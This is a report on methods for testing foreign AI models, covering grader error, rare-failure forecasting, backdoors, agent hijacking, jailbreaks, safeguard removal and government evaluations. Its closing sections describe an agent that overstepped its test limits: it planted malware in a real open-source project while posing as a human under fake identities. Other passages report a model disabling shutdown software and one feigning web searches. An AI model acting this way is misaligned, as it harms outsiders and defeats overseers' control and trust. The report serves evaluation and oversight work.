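A test run with no recorded failures is also weak evidence of safety if failures could have gone unnoticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before accepting their report that they found none. Nobody can read three million answers, so testers usually have another language model grade them, and that model makes mistakes.

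Suppose a model's true failure rate is one in 10,000, and a grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers. Among 100,000 answers, it will flag about 10 real failures and 1,000 harmless answers. Treating every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of about 1 per cent, a hundred times the true figure.

When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can distort an estimate of how common they are. Pinterest faces this problem daily because it uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1 per cent of views go to such posts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent makes about half of all detections false. Missed violations distort the estimate much less,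 because a grader that misses a tenth of them lowers the measured rate by only a tenth.

A standard formula corrects for both errors. If f is the share of harmless answers that the grader flags and r is the share of real failures it catches, the true rate is (measured rate − f) / (r − f). In the example above, this recovers one in 10,000, but only if the tester knows f almost exactly. If the tester put f at 0.9 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the estimate would be about eleven times the true rate, and at 1.1 per cent it would be negative. People would have to check about a million harmless answers to reduce the standard error of f to the size of the failure rate. Reading the 1,010 flagged answers to find the ten real failures would be far easier.

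Reading the flagged answers does not reveal the failures that the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines the grading of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a case in which the grader reported no faults. It concludes that this result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the answers. If those checks show that the grader catches one failure in five, the upper bound on the failure rate after n answers with no reported faults rises from 3/n to 15/n. The regulator should run the checks in the language it is testing, because a grader that does well on English answers may do worse on Amharic ones.

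### When the test differs from real use

The bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the requests. Answering 30,000 English exam questions without a failure is little evidence of how a model will handle medical questions in Swahili. The US standards agency NIST similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and notes that the two may differ, according to Executive Gov's summary of its guidance.

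Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to evade safeguards. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would answer one question, about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, harmfully about once in eight million attempts. For the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28 per cent. A test that included only the original question would have missed this.

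One remedy is to test models on real user requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did so at OpenAI. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, had a newer model write a replacement and graded the result. Real conversations also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only prohibited content, such as sexual or violent material. In those categories, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

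Predicting the rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2.

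A regulator has no access to OpenAI's private conversations, but it can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of them and compared the results with OpenAI's real failure rates. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. They were only somewhat worse when the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, which an outside tester would also lack. By the rule of three, a fault needs a true rate of about 0.003 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

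This method is encouraging for importing countries because a regulator can use it without the developer's cooperation. Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to fifteen models from four companies through the companies' APIs. But only OpenAI could check the estimates against real use, and it did so only for its own models. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, the products whose use is changing fastest. WildChat's users may also have little in common with the people of a particular importing country. A regulator could do better by collecting local conversations with the users' consent, but it would still need the developer's data to check how accurate its estimates were.

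### Many answers, few independent trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but test questions are often variations on one another. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a Kinyarwanda evaluation set with 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. If a model passes every row and each row is treated as a trial, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.02 per cent on the failure rate. If all the versions of a sentence pass or fail together, there are only nine independent trials, and the exact formula gives a bound of 28 per cent.

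A model's answers to similar questions are usually correlated but not identical. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accounts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the average number of questions in a family of similar questions, and ρ measures how strongly answers within a family resemble one another, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete agreement. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A run of 3,000 questions with no failures is then equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300.

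A model's answers to translations of the same question are not statistically independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the example of a multilingual test that consists of the same questions in many languages. A regulator that translates 250 questions into ten local languages will learn something about each language, but it won't have 2,500 independent trials.

Published results can also leave it unclear whether they count prompts or answers. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 test prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of such prompts. About half of the sampled answers to one of the four prompts were bad. Users would care more about the share of all answers that are harmful, but nobody can work that out from the published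 figures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Most regulators cannot run three million trials, and researchers have tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses each request's elicitation probability, which is the share of its possible answers that show the unwanted behaviour. Two requests may both look harmless when a tester tries each once, even if one produces a failure about once in a hundred tries and the other once in a million.

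The highest elicitation probability in a set of requests tends to rise as the set grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test to the logarithm of the number of requests, and extend the line to the number expected in real use. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives reasons to expect such a line.

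A test of the method on Anthropic's Claude models used generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that accurate 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

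A factor of ten is coarse, but it could help a regulator decide which dangers deserve a larger test. The forecasts that were too low are worrying because they would give false reassurance. Most of the experiments also relied on the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful sentence, and a customer often cannot see that probability. A smaller experiment used only sampled answers, at least 100 for each request, and also gave good forecasts. At 100 answers per request, a regulator could make a forecast from 1,000 requests with 100,000 answers, far fewer than three million.

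The method assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the two differ. They also did not check forecasts for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 requests to the billions that popular models receive would mean extending the line well beyond the evidence for it.

A tester who has a model's weights can estimate the chance of a rare answer more directly. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal signals to make a less safe version, which gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered version. If the original was a thousand times less likely to give that answer, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas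 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. A regulator could do this with an open-weight model that it runs itself, but not with a closed one. The experiments covered small models answering single questions, so they are weak evidence about large models that reason at length or act as agents.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated the probabilities of rarer events, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for the next word in tiny models of one to four layers. Some existing methods estimated exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the event. The best method depended on how heavily overestimates were penalized relative to underestimates. A regulator worried about catastrophic harm would prefer a method that errs on the high side.

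### Faults that wait for a condition

These methods help little when a failure depends on a condition that rarely occurs in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who lives with constant snow. If a triggering condition appears in a fraction ε of test requests, a tester needs about 3/ε requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. A condition present in one test request in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests to find, even if it affected one in ten users in some region.

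A regulator can test the model under conditions that the original tests did not cover. A local regulator may be better placed than the developer to do this, because it knows which dialects, laws, medicines and seasons those tests are likely to have missed. But choosing requests cleverly only helps when the tester has some idea of which conditions might trigger unsafe behaviour. Srivastava shows that if the triggers are scattered at random, no strategy for choosing the next request improves the odds of finding one.

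Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer training a classifier can plant a fault that nobody else could feasibly find by querying it.

Agents raise a further difficulty because they can write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and starts a dangerous one only if the first program finishes. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will ever finish, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that for every program. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, a procedure can find the answer in principle, but it can take an impractical amount of computation.

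This result rules out a method that works for every possible agent. A tester can still establish useful facts about a particular agent, especially if its designers have restricted the tools it can use. The result holds even when the tester has a full description of the agent, so a regulator with access to the weights would face the same limit as one without it.

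## Tests that governments have run on foreign models

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so a government that wants evidence about their models usually has to produce it. China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) that the research firm SemiAnalysis had reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately.

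The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. Importing countries can learn from its methods because the United States, despite having its own frontier developers, has no more access to how Chinese models are trained than Kenya has. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

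### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI tested the model's abilities in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics with nine tests, and tested its safeguards separately. Eight of the ability tests were public. CAISI built the ninth, PortBench, and keeps it private. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another language, and hidden test cases check the result.

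If a developer trains a model on public test questions, even by accident, the score overstates the model's ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with the centre, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason. But other governments cannot check whether a private test's questions are fair.

GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 per cent. Exposure to GPQA's public questions could explain why GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on that test but not on PortBench. GPQA may instead be too easy to separate the two models, since most leading models now score above 90 per cent on it.

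CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran the model on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without the prompt, which a less careful tester could have mistaken for a weakness in the model.

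Most of the ability scores come from checking the model's output against known answers or test cases. In the safeguard tests, other AI models judged whether each answer fully complied with the harmful request, so grading errors can affect the result. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against the model as much as a correct one.

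CAISI calculates the ability scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI converts the fitted abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 per cent chance.

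CAISI also expresses such gaps in performance as lengths of time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier. This overall figure leaves out large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored 32 per cent on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5.

### What the American tests found

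The table summarises five evaluations. CAISI carried out the last one jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and date of results | Tests | American comparison models | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, including security and censorship | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark; much easier to hijack and jailbreak |
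| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Eight ability tests; censorship in four languages | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine ability tests; cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind; cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine ability tests; hijacking; hacking and biology safeguards | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, several versions of Opus | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; mixed results on safeguards |
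| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Writing exploits; attacking a simulated company network | Leading models, not named | Well behind the leading American models; ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The largest differences in the 2025 evaluation concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average twelve times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in a simulated environment. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusal training), R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

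Less than a year later, none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that tailors attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. A regulator that had assumed the DeepSeek findings applied to all Chinese models would have misjudged GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how testers framed a request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. A regulator that tested only openly malicious requests would have overestimated the safeguards.

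*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 tasks on average. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

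Some of these figures are less precise than they look. A model that succeeded at none of 41 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent on similar tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so its true rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report earlier that month, and neither document explains the change to 24 per cent.

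### Choosing the comparison models

An evaluation's conclusion depends partly on which models the tester compares. In CAISI's December 2025 results, Kimi K2 Thinking scored below the best American model on seven of eight ability tests, but above gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight. A ministry that wants to run a model on its own servers cannot download GPT-5, so gpt-oss is the better comparison for that ministry.

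Cost comparisons are just as sensitive to how they are set up. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public tests or charged significantly more per unit of text. DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The calculation covered only tasks that both models solved, but buyers also pay for failed attempts, so their own costs could differ.

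The testers did not name the leading American models they compared with Kimi K3. Those models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Another government could repeat the test on Kimi K3 but would not know which American models to test alongside it.

A more serious objection is that CAISI measured the hacking abilities of closed American models with their filters switched off, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the Kimi K3 comparison therefore does not test those models as companies ordinarily serve them. For the safeguard tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI switched the American models' filters back on and tested the Chinese models without any added filters, as they would run if someone downloaded them.

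Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but both favour the American models. They are at their most capable in one set of tests and their most restricted in the other, and an ordinary customer cannot buy a version that achieves both results. The safeguard comparison is also of little use for judging Z.ai's own service, which CAISI did not test. CAISI warns that results there might differ.

### Whether the tester's nationality matters

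The US government has a commercial and strategic interest in the results of CAISI's evaluations. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and the centre is also the AI industry's main contact in government. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, though an importing country relies on foreign AI whichever supplier it chooses.

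Officials have also drawn conclusions that the tests cannot support. According to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited the Kimi K3 assessment to argue that panic over the model should stop, then said that light regulation was working. Results from 41 exploit-writing tasks and one simulated network do not provide evidence about regulation.

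Chinese commentators make a broader complaint about American research on their country's AI. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026) carried a translated report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its introduction described the alleged security threats as a way to lobby for suppressing China. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week, and the testers could run only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. A three-day deadline would probably produce thinner evidence and make it easier for politics to influence the findings.

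CAISI's published work includes results favorable to foreign models, which a propagandist would have left out. It found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than its American rival and GLM-5.2 hard to hijack. CAISI also chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, so it could not keep only the unflattering ones. Those tests put the model about eight months behind the American leaders, while the tests DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind, so the developer's selection needs at least as much scrutiny as CAISI's.

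AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down. The group tested different behaviour from CAISI, so its findings don't confirm any particular American figure, but they make it harder to dismiss concern about DeepSeek as an American invention.

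For an importing country, the limited coverage of these evaluations may be a bigger problem than bias. They use American models only for comparison, but a country that uses ChatGPT in its schools needs the same scrutiny applied to ChatGPT.

### Testing in local languages

CAISI's evaluations show how much a model's answers can depend on the language of the test. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers matched. The figure was about 26 per cent in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, with little sign of censorship in Spanish or Arabic. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that, in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading state narratives in 12 per cent of Chinese answers and 5 per cent of English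 ones. CAISI used different questions in the two evaluations, so the figures for the two models are not comparable.

A country with many Chinese speakers could badly underestimate the problem by testing in English. South Korea's National Intelligence Service ran a simple cross-language test on DeepSeek's app in early 2025. The app said kimchi came from Korea when asked in Korean, and from China when asked in Chinese. The test cost almost nothing, and a Korean agency was well placed to judge the answers. But a few examples cannot show how common such inconsistencies are.

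Singapore has tested for local harms in a more organised way. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority had people from nine Asian countries attack four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and in regional languages. They looked for cultural stereotypes, which a tester from elsewhere may not recognise. Participants in such exercises write their own prompts and vary in skill and persistence, so counts of successful attacks are not a fair way to compare languages. The prompts that worked could still go into a standard test for the next model.

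To measure the effect of language itself, a tester has to make the same requests in each language. Yong, Menghini and Bach did this in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), using 520 harmful requests. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 per cent in English. When they translated the requests into four languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, it complied with 79 per cent of them in at least one of the four. The rate for any single language was lower. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

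A regulator could repeat the experiment on a current model with a paid account and good translators. It should also check whether the harmful answers are usable, because a model that writes poor Zulu may comply but give instructions that nobody could follow. CAISI's separate scores for compliance and detail partly solve this, but a local expert would have to judge accuracy.

### What a government can do with downloaded weights

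Open-weight models are the easiest foreign models for a government to test, because nobody has to grant permission. UK AISI itself chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as candidates for the open-weight model with the strongest hacking ability. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights.

A government that runs the model itself can keep its test questions secret from the developer and retrain the model to reveal capabilities that the safeguards hide. CAISI has not done such retraining in its published evaluations. It left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

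Users can remove that training themselves. One method, abliteration, finds the internal signal associated with refusing and cancels it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that removing a model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. He cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and got an answer.

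MacCarthy argues that the safeguards of open-weight models are worth testing, though some people see no point in it. His reasons are that ordinary use also carries risks and that customers can retrain closed models to weaken their safeguards too. He is right about ordinary use, because a hospital that downloads a model will probably leave its refusal training alone, and its patients benefit if that training works. For deliberate misuse, a regulator should assume that the safeguards are gone and test a copy without them.

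Retraining could also test a newer kind of claim, that a developer has limited a model's harmful abilities. Moonshot says it deliberately limited the ability of its October 2026 Kimi model to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). If a government has the weights of such a model, it can train a copy on hacking examples and see how quickly the ability returns. If it returns after a day of cheap training, the limit offers little protection against a determined attacker.

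The weights do not come with a record of how the developer produced them. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying it trained the base version of V3 on "plain web pages and e-books", some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. That description is too general to show whether the training data included a regulator's test questions, or which behaviours the model learned from OpenAI's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The same is true of any model whose training outsiders cannot examine, including American ones.

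Hosting the model is also a practical obstacle. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. A small country could rent such hardware for a few weeks or share it with its neighbours. It could also pay a company that already hosts the model, but it would have to trust that company to run the right version with the right settings.

### The limits of testing a retail product

Computing power is rarely the difficulty in testing a closed model, because the developer supplies it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British estimate that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network costs about £65. Most countries can afford that, but they have to test through the same kind of account as any other customer.

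On such an account, a tester often cannot tell whether a filter intervened or the model lacked the ability. CAISI avoided this problem because it had versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with the filters off. An importing regulator without that access should record refusals separately from failed attempts and treat its ability scores as minimums. Counting every refusal as a failure would make a model with strong filters seem less capable than it is, leaving the country unprepared if someone found a way past them.

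Usage limits restrict how large a test a regulator can run. One run of ExploitBench allows a model up to 300 messages on each of 41 tasks, or 12,300 in all, and a regulator would want several runs. Business accounts usually have higher limits than consumer ones, but a regulator that tests only through a business account may miss filters and instructions that the developer adds to the consumer app. It could run the full test on the business account and repeat a small sample in the app to see whether the answers differ.

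Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, and a jailbreak test is an attempt to do so. A developer that detects the attempt may close the account, and it cannot easily tell a regulator from a criminal. The regulator could ask for permission, but the developer would then know which account to watch and could treat it differently.

Governments that buy AI services can do better by writing a right to test into the contract. The clause can allow jailbreak attempts, raise usage limits, and let the regulator use ordinary accounts that the developer cannot identify. In Japan, it would be a modest addition to the verification that the procurement guideline already requires. Countries with less purchasing power could negotiate such a clause together.

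## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

A contract that permits testing lets a regulator run more tests on a model, but the regulator still sees only the model's outputs, and only under test conditions. How much the regulator can conclude depends on what it misses by not seeing inside the model, and on whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### How much access an audit needs

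*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only a model's outputs can miss serious faults and misread the ones they find. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and these guesses have proved an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and planted faults. Testers also cannot study parts of a system, such as its filters, separately. Explanations of a model's behaviour based only on its outputs are often wrong.

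With full access, a tester can calculate which changes to a request would bring the model closer to a harmful answer, instead of finding them by trial and error. Casper and colleagues list fifteen things an auditor might do, and only four are possible with queries alone. Another four depend on "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the model.

A proposal for "de facto white-box" access may interest importing countries. The tester can run any analysis on the model's internals but works through a special API or in a secure room, which prevents copying of the weights. This would address a developer's fear of theft, but the developer would still have to agree to it.

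Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, are more positive about black-box testing. They think every auditor should at least be able to do it, and that it has advantages of its own. An output certainly came from the system under test, whereas other evidence is less conclusive about how the system behaves. The same test works on different models and needs no revision when a developer changes its training methods. It exposes no trade secrets and takes few enough resources to repeat often. They accept that outputs cannot show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need further access to find this out.

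Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a country allows at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, and 300 trials produce none. If the law presumes that the model complies, the presumption stands. If the developer has to prove compliance, 300 clean trials are too few, because the rule of three requires 3,000. A country that cannot get more access to the model can still decide who bears the burden of proof.

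Later measurements suggest that the value of internal access depends on the question. Sheahan and Carroll's estimates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were only somewhat worse when the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, but Angell and colleagues needed access to a model's internals to estimate rare failures from a small sample. Outputs seem to work fairly well for counting common faults that are visible in the answer. They are much less useful for finding rare faults or explaining why a fault occurs. In a British test in July 2026, even testers with unusual access found this hard to explain.

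### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. Both choices were common practice in tests of a model's full ability.

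On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Staff stopped every run within an hour and reviewed the records of all 122. In ten runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

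Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) relays the company's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly told Mythos 5 that the intended route into the test network was off limits. After permitted methods failed, it noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, and set out to plant malware in a GitHub project for that machine to download. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer opened some of its other code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. The model then created another identity to vouch for the change. A maintainer refused the change, but the model kept pressing for approval until it used up its allowance of text and the run ended. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of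 dishonesty".

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance. It accepted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone or monitored the runs as they happened. The mistake in the instructions does not explain all of the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

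Open internet access and disabled filters made the attack possible, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the behaviour unsurprising given those conditions. But the institute ran six other models under the same two conditions, and only one of their 79 runs went out of bounds, so the model itself was probably part of the cause.

### What nine runs out of 43 can establish

Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 36 per cent. The interval is probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

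The figures for the other models are even less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of bounds in one run of 35, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 15 per cent. The remaining five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their combined runs. If the institute divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, too few to rule out a true rate as high as about 28 per cent. A regulator could not use this test to certify any one of the five as safer than Mythos 5.

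The attack on the open-source project happened in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If that was the true rate, a regulator that ran the test ten times would have had a 79 per cent chance of never seeing such an attack. It would probably have seen some lesser overreach, because at 21 per cent per run the chance of seeing none in ten runs is only about one in ten.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's scan of roughly 141,000 of its own transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about two in 100,000. It later found a fourth case among transcripts with internet access that the scan had left out. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

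The figures of two in 100,000 and 21 per cent measure different things. Anthropic counted only break-ins, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action, and its tasks were hard and sometimes close to impossible. A regulator therefore learns little from a rate of misbehaviour without knowing the task, the safeguards in force, the definition of a failure and the number of runs. Anthropic's missed case also shows that a company with complete records can overlook a serious event, which is a reason for caution when a developer reports finding none.

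### Replaying the attack

An agent that attacks only when it has good reason to think the target is part of an exercise is less worrying than one that attacks regardless. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 described the maintainers as simulated "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for UK AISI, tested how far this mistake explained the attack.

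Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers went back to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change, then edited the summary. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person or that the connection was real. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied realistic replies in place of the internet.

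After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its actions did not change, and with 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, it attacked in three of 25 samples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 31 per cent.

Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations that they described as harmful when asked. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

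Many cheap tests consist of questions about what a model would do or whether some action is acceptable. Anyone with a retail account can run thousands of them. The replays suggest that a model's answers are poor evidence of what it will do forty steps into a difficult task.

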